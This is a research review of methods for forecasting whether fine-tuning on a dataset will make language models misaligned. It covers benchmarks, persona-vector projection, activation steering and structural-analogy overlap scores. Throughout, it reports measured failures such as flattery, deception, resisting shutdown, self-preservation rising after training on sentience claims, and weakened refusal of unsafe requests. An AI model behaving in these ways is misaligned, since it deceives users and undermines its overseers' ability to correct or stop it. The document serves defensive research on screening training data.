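A developer choosing between datasets needs to know in advance how much harm each would do. Neither distance from the training data nor a regression on a fine-tuned model's scores can show this, and people are also poor at predicting it. Experts surveyed before the emergent misalignment finding was published did not foresee it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning researchers identified a dataset's side effect in 63% of trials, where chance was 50%. A leading language model identified it in 86%.

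### A benchmark of forecasting questions

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 forecasting questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as flattery, deception and resisting shutdown. Each asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make one of these failures more common.

Ten of the datasets each show one kind of failure in one domain, such as flattery in business advice or invented statistics in medicine. Six contain accurate answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two ordinary collections of training conversations, and ten of those datasets have flawed examples mixed in.

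To measure each failure, the researchers used 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four answers, one of them misaligned. In one question, a user suggests that putting all their savings into high-risk investments is bold and smart, and the misaligned answer agrees enthusiastically. A model answers each question 20 times, and its failure rate is the share of misaligned choices, averaged over the questions.

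A failure counts as having emerged if the increase after fine-tuning meets two conditions:

- **Consistency.** The rate rises across the 200 questions more than chance would explain (p < 0.05 in a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each question before and after).
- **Size.** The average increase exceeds a threshold τ = μ + Kσ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the same model showed after fine-tuning on the six accurate datasets. The researchers chose K for each model so that harmless training would cross the threshold at most about 5% of the time.

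Suppose harmless training raises a model's rate of flattery by 0.4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2. An increase then has to exceed 1 point to count. Like Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison with secure code, this excludes changes that any fine-tuning would cause. The threshold can be very low for a stable model, and 15% of the failures that emerged from flawed data were increases of less than 1 point.

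The researchers fitted their forecaster to results from 12 weaker models and 20 datasets. They tested it on the five strongest models and nine other datasets, so both the model and the dataset in every test question were new to it. This left 426 test questions, and the failure emerged in 95 of them (22%).

The test is a weaker check on new data than on new models. Only five of the nine test datasets contained flawed examples, and the flaws were either flattery or deliberately weak help with coding. Results were similar overall across 200 other random splits, though individual splits varied widely.

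### Four signals and one equation

Chen and colleagues combined four signals that are available before the target model is fine-tuned:

- **α, the base rate,** is how often this failure emerged in the earlier fine-tuning runs.
- **γ, the specific push,** is how coherently the dataset pushes a model toward this failure. GPT-5 searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 examples and writes a short report. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then scores the push from 0 to 100, and the researchers average five such scores.
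- **B, the general push,** is the dataset's highest γ for any of the failures.
- **b, the starting rate,** is how often the target model already chooses the misaligned answers.

Logistic regression turns these into a probability p:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=-1.97+0.96\,\alpha-0.50\,\gamma+2.40\,B-0.19\,b$$

Each signal is scaled so that 0 is the average in the training data and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The forecast is 12% when all four signals are average, 48% when γ and B are both one standard deviation higher, and 71% when α is too.

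### How good were the forecasts?

Two scores measure different qualities of a forecast. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score measures how close the probabilities are to what happened:

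$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

where y is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 adds 0.09 to the sum if the failure emerges and 0.49 if it doesn't.

| Forecaster | Information supplied | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The target model itself | Descriptions and 100 training examples | 0.448 |
| Leading models, prompted | The same | 0.48 to 0.65 |
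| Inkling, an open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | The same | 0.682 |
| Three leading models | The same, plus results from weaker models fine-tuned on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Descriptions, examples and the four signals | 0.785 |
| Logistic regression | The four signals | 0.801 |

The 426 test questions contain 31,445 pairs in which the failure emerged in one case and not in the other. In about 80% of these pairs, the regression gave the higher probability to the case where the failure emerged. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.134, about 23% lower than the 0.174 from always forecasting 25%, roughly the rate in the training data. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases almost as well with the same four signals, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the constant forecast's.

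Models forecasting their own behaviour did slightly worse than guessing. The target models were generally weaker than the other forecasters, so this may not mean that models are especially bad at predicting themselves. Two leading models did no better when shown 350 training examples instead of 100.

### A general push toward misbehaviour

The regression gave by far the largest weight to B, the general push, and a negative weight to γ, the match with the specific failure. Those weights are hard to interpret because B and γ have a correlation of 0.97. When Chen and colleagues fitted versions of the equation to the same data, AUROC was 0.797 with all four signals, 0.802 without γ, 0.809 without B, and 0.736 without either. Reading the dataset therefore improved the forecast, but it's unclear from the weights which of the two scores was responsible.

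Reading the data helped to identify dangerous datasets but not the particular failures they would cause. For a given dataset, α and b alone ranked the failures with an AUROC of 0.841, and adding the two scores from reading the data did not change this. For a given failure, adding those scores raised the AUROC for ranking cases from 0.700 to 0.792. Nadaf's first-step score, by contrast, ranked test questions better than it ranked datasets.

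This suggests that spillover comes more from a general change in the model's character than from a specific match between training and test. The datasets with the highest B also tended to cause the most kinds of failure (a correlation of 0.79). If training on flattery in business mainly taught a model one relation between adviser and client, we would expect it to increase some failures much more than others, and a score for the specific match should have helped predict which ones.

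The benchmark does not directly test structural overlap, though. Each failure rate is an average over 200 questions set in many situations, so the forecasts cover which failures will emerge but not in which domains. Each of the ten flawed datasets also pairs one failure with one domain, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the failure from the effect of the domain. A structural score might still predict that flattery learned in business will spread more to medicine than to history. To be useful, it would have to improve on α and B, which use no information about how domains correspond.

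A score based on the data alone also cannot predict some of the variation in outcomes. In the training results, differences between models accounted for 19% of the variance, after allowing for failures and datasets. Another 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset, or from noise.

### From a forecast to cleaner data

A multiple-choice question offers a misaligned answer that the model might never write unprompted. Chen and colleagues tested whether the forecasts were useful outside this format by using them to filter 1,000 ordinary training conversations. A classifier removed 244 conversations that showed a behaviour flagged by the forecast, and they fine-tuned several models on the rest.

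| Model | Nothing removed | 244 removed using forecasts | 244 removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion parameters | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

The figures are the percentage points of misalignment that fine-tuning added on the multiple-choice questions. Forecast-based cleaning helped in all three models, but random removal helped more in GPT-4.1. In a separate test, another model held conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1, and a judge rated how concerning GPT-4.1's behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average rating was 2.91 with forecast-based cleaning and 2.95 without it, a difference well within the uncertainty.

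All the results come from supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, with one set of training settings per model. Commercial training often uses far more data and adds reinforcement learning, so the equation may not work there.

### Predicting fine-tuning from a prompt

Putting training examples in a prompt takes much less computation than fine-tuning on them. If the two change a model in the same way, a prompt could serve as a trial run. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared this with other ways of forecasting. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time, such as cooperation or spitefulness, and measured the change in the other traits of a set of 24. They then correlated each forecast with the actual spillover:

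| Basis of the forecast | Requires fine-tuning? | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | Yes | 0.71 |
| Eight examples in the prompt, base model | No | 0.67 |
| An instruction to show the trait | No | 0.58 |
| Average effect of training on other traits | Yes | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | No | About 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | No | 0.32 |
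| The models' predictions about themselves | No | 0.24 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction | Yes | 0.18 |
| Eight examples in the prompt, instruction-tuned model | No | 0.16 |

Examples in the prompt predicted spillover well for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that had only been pretrained, but poorly for the instruction-tuned version. For the instruction-tuned version, a plain instruction to show the trait predicted spillover better. This result matters more to most developers, who usually start from an instruction-tuned model.

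The best forecast came from fine-tuning other models on the same data. This result and the weaker-model results in the benchmark both support using a small model as a stand-in for a large one. The small model still has to be trained, but it can provide a forecast before the large one is trained.

The average effect of training on other traits predicted spillover nearly as well, even though it doesn't depend on which trait the model is learning. Hunter and colleagues call this average effect drift. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, drift mostly moved traits toward their levels in the base model, with a correlation of 0.88, which suggests that fine-tuning partly undoes earlier training. Zhang and colleagues found a weaker link of the same kind, with an average correlation of about 0.30 between pretrained and misaligned models' scores on the same questions. That correlation could also arise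 because any model answers some questions worse than others.

Drift is further evidence for a general change, but the effects also depended on which trait was trained. Training on claims of sentience raised self-preservation in all three models, and training on cooperation made them more willing to help with harmful requests. Neither effect would have been obvious from the training data.

The low correlation between opposite directions also limits symmetric scores such as cosine similarity. If spillover in the two directions has equal variance and correlation r, no symmetric score can correlate with it by more than

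$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

At r = 0.18, the ceiling is about 0.77. This estimate is rough because the comparison of directions left out some pairs and each training run used a single seed.

#### Training a model to predict itself

A model may be able to learn to predict spillover better from examples in its prompt. To teach it, researchers fine-tune copies of the model on many domains and record how each copy answers questions in the other domains. They then train the original model to give the same answers as a copy when its prompt contains only a few examples from that copy's training data.

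In a trial with 100 domains of advice, a model with 4 billion parameters was trained on half of them to predict how harmful a fine-tuned copy's answers would be. Its predictions improved, and they beat both prompting without training and forecasts that ignored either the training domain or the test domain. A model with 0.5 billion parameters did not achieve this. All the data consisted of bad advice, so a person who had seen a few examples could probably have guessed the pattern. The researchers could not reproduce surprising generalization in models small enough for their experiments, so the method's most important use remains untested.

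### Adding the training data to the activations

The forecasters in the benchmark read the data as text. White-box methods use the model's activations instead, which could reveal patterns that a reader would miss. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose one for a task they call Data2Behavior. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who found the toxic persona feature.) The method has four steps:

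1. Run the original model on each training example and record the activation at the last word position in every layer.
2. Average these activations over the dataset, which gives one vector for each layer.
3. Ask the original model a test question, and add a multiple of these vectors to its activations as it answers.
4. Count how often the behaviour of interest appears.

If h̄ is the average for a layer and a is the activation on the test question, the altered activation is

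$$\tilde a=a+s\,\bar h,\qquad \bar h=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i$$

where s sets the strength. The average h̄ is the same kind of centre from which Li and colleagues measured a prompt's distance. Here it changes the model's answers directly, and no weights change.

The researchers tested datasets that produce a preference for something the examples never mention, as in subliminal learning. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the rates at which it named each favourite were:

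| Preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts were close for the first two. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but was far too small, and the forecast for New York City had the wrong direction. Neither a keyword search of the data nor GPT-4o as a judge detected any of these preferences. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method forecast increases of 23.4 points for New York City and 21.6 for pandas. The actual increases were 2.2 and 61.8, so someone using the forecasts to choose which dataset to inspect would have picked the wrong one.

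The choice of s is another weakness. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a real forecast needs a rule for choosing s before the outcome is known. With four training examples, the forecast for Reagan was 15.6% at s = 1, 17.6% at s = 2 and 0% at s = 3, where the model's output broke down.

The method also did little to distinguish insecure code from secure code. It forecast that unsafe-answer rates would rise from 40.8% before training to 44.9% and 45.1%. The actual rates were 45.4% and 47.9%. The method therefore correctly forecast a small increase for both datasets, but this experiment did not reproduce the usual contrast between them. The method's main advantage is speed. On the 14-billion-parameter model, it took about 450 seconds, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning.

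### Projecting the data onto a persona

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or flattery. Runjin Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the forecasting benchmark, proposed using these vectors in 2025 to screen training data. For a training prompt q with answer y, let y′ be the answer the model would give before fine-tuning. The projection difference is

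$$P(q,y)=v\cdot\bigl(a(q,y)-a(q,y')\bigr)$$

where v is the persona vector and a is the activation on a prompt and its answer. If the training answer measures 3 along the malice direction and the model's own answer measures 1, the score is 2, so training on this example should make the model more malicious. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because an example can't teach much if the model would already have answered that way. A faster version leaves out the subtraction.

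In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on datasets that were half harmless and half flawed, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They scored the examples, removed the highest or lowest, and retrained the models. The projections worked well for bad medical advice and offensive opinions, which were fairly close to the questions used to test for malice. They were much less reliable for mistakes in school mathematics, where the faster version sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

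The faster version did better on a real collection of conversations. Training a base model on all of them raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the faster version rated safest gave a score of 0.8, with the same ability to follow instructions.

#### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

A similar subtraction works for preference training, in which each prompt has a preferred answer and a rejected one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features in both answers and grouped the features that tended to occur together. Features that are more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones should become more common in the model's own answers after training.

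They also made forecasts for particular parts of the data. Let u be the amount by which a group of features m is more active in the preferred answer to a prompt than in the rejected one. For a set of similar prompts S, the forecast is

$$\Delta_{S,m}=\operatorname{mean}_{i\in S}(u_{i,m})-\operatorname{mean}_{i\notin S}(u_{i,m})$$

Suppose features of agreement have an average u of 0.30 on speculative physics questions and 0.05 elsewhere. Then Δ is 0.25, and the model should become more agreeable on speculative physics in particular.

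The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a widely used preference dataset. Forecasts for the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation in how much the features changed, and forecasts for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. The method correctly forecast that the model would refuse fewer unsafe requests, and it also flagged a tendency to go along with dubious physics.

These figures are much better than those for spillover between traits, but the task is easier because Bhalla and colleagues measured the changes on prompts from the training collection. The method therefore forecasts what a model will learn from its data, including unintended lessons, but it has not yet been shown to forecast where those lessons will spread.

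### Forecasting and attribution

Attribution starts from the other end. Someone has already trained a model and seen it misbehave, and wants to know which training examples were responsible. A common tool is the influence function, which estimates how giving one training example slightly more weight would change a chosen output. Kowal and colleagues found that it often selects examples that merely share wording with the test question. Their own method, Concept Influence, replaces the output with the strength of a direction v, such as a persona vector:

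$$I_v(z)=-\nabla f_v(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here f_v(x) is the strength of v on test prompt x, L(z) is the loss on training example z, and H describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights.

On all four mixed datasets, Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions did. A model trained on all of the mixed code data had a malice score of only about 1, while one trained on just the most influential examples scored roughly ten times as high. These rankings are only available after the first training run, so they can improve the next run but can't forecast the first.

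The formula also explains why projection is a weaker method when the training and test domains differ. Ignoring the curvature H reduces the score to

$$I_v(z)\approx v^{\top}M\,g_z,\qquad M=J_xJ_z^{\top}$$

where g_z is the direction in which the activation on z would have to move to reduce the loss, and each J records how an activation responds to changes in the weights. M is a version of the kernel from the discussion of gradients, applied to activations. Kowal and colleagues showed that projection follows if M is replaced by the identity matrix and g_z by the difference between the two answers' activations.

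Without M, the score no longer depends on the test prompt x, so a training example gets the same score whether the test question is about medicine, marriage or tax. Projection can forecast that a trait will grow, but not which domains will be affected, because any information about that was in M. Concept Influence, which keeps M, is slower. It took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the projection difference and 57 for the faster version.

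### No forecaster uses a map of relations

None of these forecasters explicitly maps relations between domains, so none matches the doctor with the financial adviser or counts the relations that carry over. They use the text of the data, averages or projections of its activations, or extrapolation from other training runs. GPT-5's report on a dataset might mention that an adviser flatters a client, but the scoring then reduces the report to one number per failure.

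Hunter and colleagues forecast spillover from a table of how strongly pairs of traits, such as narcissism and power-seeking, go together in people. Their forecast had a correlation of 0.32 with actual spillover. This is the closest thing to a forecast based on shared relational structure, but it uses correlations between traits rather than correspondences between the roles in two domains, so it doesn't show how well a structural forecast would do.

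## How could structural overlap be measured and tested against its rivals?

A forecast based on shared relations needs an overlap score that two research groups could compute separately and agree on. Counting by hand, as in the comparison of doctors and financial advisers, doesn't meet that standard, because the result depends largely on which relations the person counting chooses. Analogy researchers have developed several other methods for different purposes, but each has weaknesses that would matter for forecasting where fine-tuning generalizes.

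### The structure-mapping engine

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner turned Gentner's theory into a program, SME, in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*. SME takes a description of each domain in logical statements, such as GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)). Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate its three stages with an analogy between water and heat. Water flows through a pipe from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is greater, and heat flows along a metal bar from warm coffee to an ice cube.

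1. **Match.** SME pairs every relation in one domain with every identical relation in the other, even where the pairs conflict. The coffee's greater temperature matches both the beaker's greater pressure and its greater diameter.
2. **Group and score.** SME collects the matches into consistent groups, in which each element has only one partner. The group that includes pressure scores 0.98, and the other two score 0.02 and 0.0004.
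3. **Merge.** SME starts with the best group and adds any others that are consistent with it. Here there are none.

The scoring implements Gentner's preference for connected systems of relations. In *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling*, Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) explain that each match adds part of its score to the matches it connects. Suppose every match starts with 1 point and a higher-order match adds half a point to each of the two relations it links. For medical and financial advice, the causal link gets 1 point, the two relations it connects get 1.5 each, and "knows more than" gets 1, for a total of 5. Losing "knows more than" would lower the total by 1 point, but losing the causal link would lower it by 2.

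SME's total score grows with the size of the descriptions, so comparing pairs of domains requires a correction. One option is to divide by the training domain's score when matched with itself.

SME works well when the descriptions are good. Donvito and Lieto (2026) report in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* that it solved 22 of 24 problems from Raven's matrices, a test of visual reasoning, using descriptions of the shapes produced by another program. But SME can't read ordinary text, and it normally matches only relations with the same name, so it would miss the match between "recommends" and "advises" unless something first replaced both with a more general term. Critics have also objected that a person who writes both descriptions by hand has already found most of the analogy.

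### Relations extracted by a language model

*FAME* (Jacob, Shani and Shahaf, 2023) automated the descriptions. The program needs only the names of the elements in each domain. It collects phrases that link each pair of elements within a domain, such as "revolves around", from databases, search suggestions and the language model GPT-3. An embedding model turns the phrases into vectors, so "revolves around" can match "orbits". The program then looks for the one-to-one pairing of elements between the two domains that makes their relations most similar.

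It found the whole correct pairing in 77.8% of 36 problems with about three elements per domain, compared with 13.1% expected from guessing. On ten other problems, it scored 90%, while people scored 70.2%. When asked for the pairings directly, GPT-3.5 got 44% or 58% of the 36 problems right, depending on the prompt's layout. Current models are much stronger, so these figures may understate what the approach can do now.

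Some of the program's errors would be serious in a study of spillover. For example, it treated "produce" and "is produced by" as nearly the same relation. If it did the same with "advises" and "is advised by", it could not distinguish the adviser from the client.

Stories are harder because the program also has to identify the elements. In *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used language models with 8 billion parameters to split stories into events and describe each event in general terms. For example, "Johnny had too many projects" became "tasks workload" and "struggle". A matching program then chose the most analogous of four stories, so chance accuracy was 25%. With a Qwen model, accuracy was 17% using the original events and 46% using the general descriptions.

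Even the general descriptions kept some surface similarity. When the correct story looked different from the original and the wrong one looked similar, matching events gave at most about 42% accuracy, below the 50% expected by chance. The program beat chance in every category only after the model reduced each story to one phrase, which left no relations to match. An overlap score with this flaw would partly measure surface similarity, the rival explanation it is meant to be tested against.

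For a test on fine-tuning, the language model should describe each domain separately, from a prompt that doesn't mention the domain it will be compared with. Otherwise the model might word the two sets of relations alike to fit the analogy.

### Gromov–Wasserstein distance

Gromov–Wasserstein distance requires neither named relations nor a pairing chosen in advance. It compares the distances within one domain with the distances within the other:

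$$GW(D,D')=\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\bigl(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\bigr)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

Here D_ij is the distance between elements i and j in the first domain, and D′_kl is the distance between k and l in the second. Each element has a fixed weight to distribute, and Γ_ik is the share of the total weight that pairs i with k. A score of 0 means that some pairing makes all the distances agree.

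Suppose that a model's activations give these distances:

| Medicine | Distance | Finance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor to patient | 3 | Adviser to client | 3 |
| Doctor to treatment | 4 | Adviser to investment | 4 |
| Patient to treatment | 5 | Client to investment | 6 |

Each element has a weight of 1/3. If we pair the doctor with the adviser, the patient with the client and the treatment with the investment, only the last distance differs, by 1. The sum counts each pair of elements twice, with a weight of 1/9 each time, so the result is 2/9, or 0.22. Pairing the patient with the investment and the treatment with the client makes all three distances differ by 1 and gives 0.67. No other pairing gives less than 0.22, so that is the Gromov–Wasserstein distance.

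*Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* used the method to match words between languages. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) used it in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* to compare how people and GPT models judge the similarity of 93 colours. They also included two standard colour formulas, LAB and RGB. The table compares each with people who have typical colour vision.

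| Source of the distances | Rank correlation, colours already paired | Colours paired correctly by Gromov–Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Random matching would recover about 1% of the pairs. GPT-4 and LAB had similar correlations, but only GPT-4's distances were close enough to the human ones to recover most of the pairs. Two sets of distances can therefore correlate highly, as measured in representational similarity analysis, and still differ greatly in detail.

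The method can't detect the direction of a relation, because the distance between doctor and patient is the same whichever one advises the other. It also can't distinguish two spaces with the same internal distances, as *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) notes, and domains with quite different relations could have the same distances. With only three elements, this could easily happen by chance. The search can also settle on a pairing that isn't the best one, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times for each comparison.

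### Overlap inside a language model

In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) used distances within domains to look for analogies in language models, with the pairing between domains fixed in advance. They made a vector for each concept from a model's activations and subtracted the vectors of concepts in the same domain to represent the steps between them, such as from icy to boiling water. They tested whether the similarities among these steps matched the similarities among the corresponding steps between temperatures, such as from 1 °C to 100 °C.

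In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rank correlation was 0.62. Shuffled pairings averaged 0.31, because any two steps that share a concept are similar whatever the pairing, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than the raw score. Corresponding steps pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.07, so comparing the vectors directly would have missed most of the similarity.

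The results were much weaker for domains like those in the fine-tuning experiments. Cowley and colleagues compared medicine, law, dentistry, property sales and teaching, using the same six roles in each, so that doctor, patient and clinic matched lawyer, client and law firm. Only two of the ten pairs of professions scored significantly above their shuffled pairings. They suggest that the professions were so similar overall that other likenesses hid the shared roles. The test also had little power, because six roles allow only 720 pairings and the p-value can't fall below 1/720, or about 0.0014. In its present form, this score would be a poor way to rank domains of professional advice.

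### Human ratings

People can judge relations that no program extracts. They could rate how soundly one domain supports conclusions about another, as students did with stories in a study by Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, and separately rate how similar the topics are.

Averaging ratings from several people reduces noise. If the scores of two raters typically correlate at 0.3, the averages of two groups of ten would correlate at about 0.81. Averaging doesn't remove errors that many people share, though. In the experiment by Jacob and colleagues, 15% of people paired water with temperature instead of heat in one problem, perhaps because the words "water" and "temperature" go together. Raters who know the results on emergent misalignment might rate what they expect to spread instead of what the domains have in common. The ratings should come from people who don't know those results, or at least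 don't know what the study is for.

### Varying one thing at a time

A good test would change the relations while keeping topic and format fixed, which Askin and colleagues' grid of domains and tasks did not do. Suppose that a model learns to give harmful answers to patients who ask about their own treatment. The test prompts could vary three things:

- **Relations.** The user asks for advice about their own decision, or asks what to tell a neighbour about the neighbour's decision.
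- **Topic.** The decision concerns medicine or finance.
- **Format.** The user writes an ordinary question or fills in a form with labelled fields.

When a neighbour suffers the consequences, only two of the four relations in the original sketch still hold between the assistant and the user, so the overlap is 0.5. The scorer must pair assistant with assistant and user with user across domains. Otherwise it could pair the patient with the neighbour and return an overlap of 1.

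The next table gives invented rates of misaligned answers for the eight combinations.

| Who bears the cost | Medicine, question | Medicine, form | Finance, question | Finance, form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 40% | 24% | 30% | 16% |
| Neighbour | 28% | 14% | 18% | 6% |

In the four comparisons that change only the relations, the rate falls by 12, 10, 12 and 10 points, an average of 11. The same calculation gives 9 points for topic and 14 for format, so in this example relations matter, but less than format. Comparing the 6% in the last cell with the rate in a model trained on harmless answers would give a rough idea of the general change in character, although that cell still shares half the relations.

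The prompts in all eight cells need to offer equal opportunity for harmful answers. Each cell should also serve as the training set in turn, as in Goudarzi and colleagues' rotating design.

### Decisions to make before training

The grid has only two levels of overlap and two topics, so testing whether a score predicts spillover requires more domains. With 12 domains, for example, and one model fine-tuned on each, testing every model on the other 11 domains gives 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs.

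The researchers should publish the overlap scores before training any of these models. Beforehand, they should also fix the layer for any score based on activations, the threshold at which an answer counts as misaligned, and the smallest improvement in prediction that would count as a success. Otherwise, they could find a score that predicts well only by chance. With 12 independent observations and no real relationship, correlations typically fall within about 0.3 of zero, but the highest correlation among ten independent scores would average about 0.45. Choosing among ten layers would also inflate the result, though by less, because scores from neighbouring layers are not independent.

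The overlap score has to compete with cheaper predictors:

- **Text-embedding similarity** between the prompts in the two domains, which mostly reflects topic and wording.
- **The base rate** of the behaviour in the test domain before fine-tuning.
- **Representational distance** between the two domains in the original model.

The colour experiment shows why such baselines are needed, since a standard formula came close to GPT-4's correlation with human judgments. A useful extra baseline would use the same matching program to compare elements instead of relations. *Zero-shot visual reasoning through probabilistic analogical mapping* describes a program with a single weight α that allows this:

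$$\text{score}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{relation similarity}+\alpha\times\text{object similarity}$$

The program scores only relations at α = 0 and only the objects themselves at α = 1. If both settings predict spillover equally well, matching relations predicts no better than matching objects.

The predictors also need testing on domains not used to fit them. A random split of the 132 pairs would put medicine in both halves, and a predictor could do well by learning that medical prompts are easy to misalign. A better method is to leave out two domains at a time, fit the predictor on the 90 ordered pairs among the other ten, and predict the two ordered pairs between the omitted domains. Repeating this for all 66 combinations gives a prediction for every pair. This requires no further fine-tuning because only the small statistical model is refitted.

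### Controlling for surface similarity

Because domains with similar relations often have similar topics, the analysis has to separate the two. Partial correlation estimates how much of the link between overlap and spillover remains after allowing for surface similarity:

$$r_{OT\cdot S}=\frac{r_{OT}-r_{OS}\,r_{ST}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{OS}^2)(1-r_{ST}^2)}}$$

where O is overlap, T is transfer of the unwanted behaviour and S is surface similarity. Suppose that overlap correlates with spillover at 0.5 and with surface similarity at 0.7, and that surface similarity correlates with spillover at 0.6. Then

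$$r_{OT\cdot S}=\frac{0.5-0.7\times0.6}{\sqrt{0.51\times0.64}}\approx0.14$$

Overlap alone accounts for 25% of the variation in spillover. After the control, it accounts for about 2% of what surface similarity leaves unexplained.

Even the 0.14 could come from measuring surface similarity badly. If 20% of the variation in the surface score is random error, its true correlations with overlap and spillover are about 0.78 and 0.67, rather than the observed 0.7 and 0.6, and the partial correlation falls to −0.05. Because a noisy surface measure can make the structural hypothesis look better supported than it is, researchers should use the best one available.

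### 132 pairs from 12 domains

Each of the 12 domains appears in 22 of the 132 ordered pairs. Unusually harmful medical training data, for example, would affect all 11 pairs that start from medicine. The study has 132 results but only 12 independent sources of data, so treating the pairs as independent makes the correlations look much more certain than they are. The table gives approximate 95% intervals.

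| Correlation | If 132 pairs were independent | With 12 independent observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, before control | 0.36 to 0.62 | −0.10 to 0.83 |
| 0.14, after control | −0.03 to 0.30 | −0.50 to 0.68 |

The last column is a cautious limit, because the pairs do add some information. A fairer method is a permutation test, which shuffles the domain names in the table of overlap scores while keeping each domain's scores together, then counts how often a shuffled table predicts spillover at least as well as the real one.

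By the cautious count, distinguishing a partial correlation of 0.5 from zero would take about 17 domains, and distinguishing one of 0.14 would take almost 200. Extra random seeds would reduce the noise in each result but not add domains. Choosing domains so that overlap and surface similarity are nearly unrelated would help more, because controlling for surface similarity would then remove little of the correlation.

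### Results that would count against structure

The structural hypothesis would be seriously weakened if overlap did not improve forecasts for held-out domains beyond the baselines, provided the study had enough domains to detect a useful improvement. A partial correlation near zero would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if its interval were −0.1 to 0.1, but inconclusive if the interval were −0.5 to 0.7.

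In the eight-cell design, the structural-overlap hypothesis predicts fewer misaligned answers when the relations change but the topic and format stay the same. If the rate did not change in those comparisons but fell when the format changed, format would be the better explanation. Similar rates in all eight cells, well above those of a model trained on harmless answers, would favour a general change in the model's character as the explanation.

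Researchers could also shuffle the roles, pairing doctors with clients and patients with advisers. If overlap still predicted spillover just as well, its success could not come from matching the roles correctly.

A failure of one score would not necessarily rule out the others. For example, relations extracted from text might fail to predict spillover while distances in the model's activations succeed, if the model doesn't represent the relations the text describes. Researchers should therefore name one main score in advance, because if they could switch to another after every failure, no result would count against the hypothesis.
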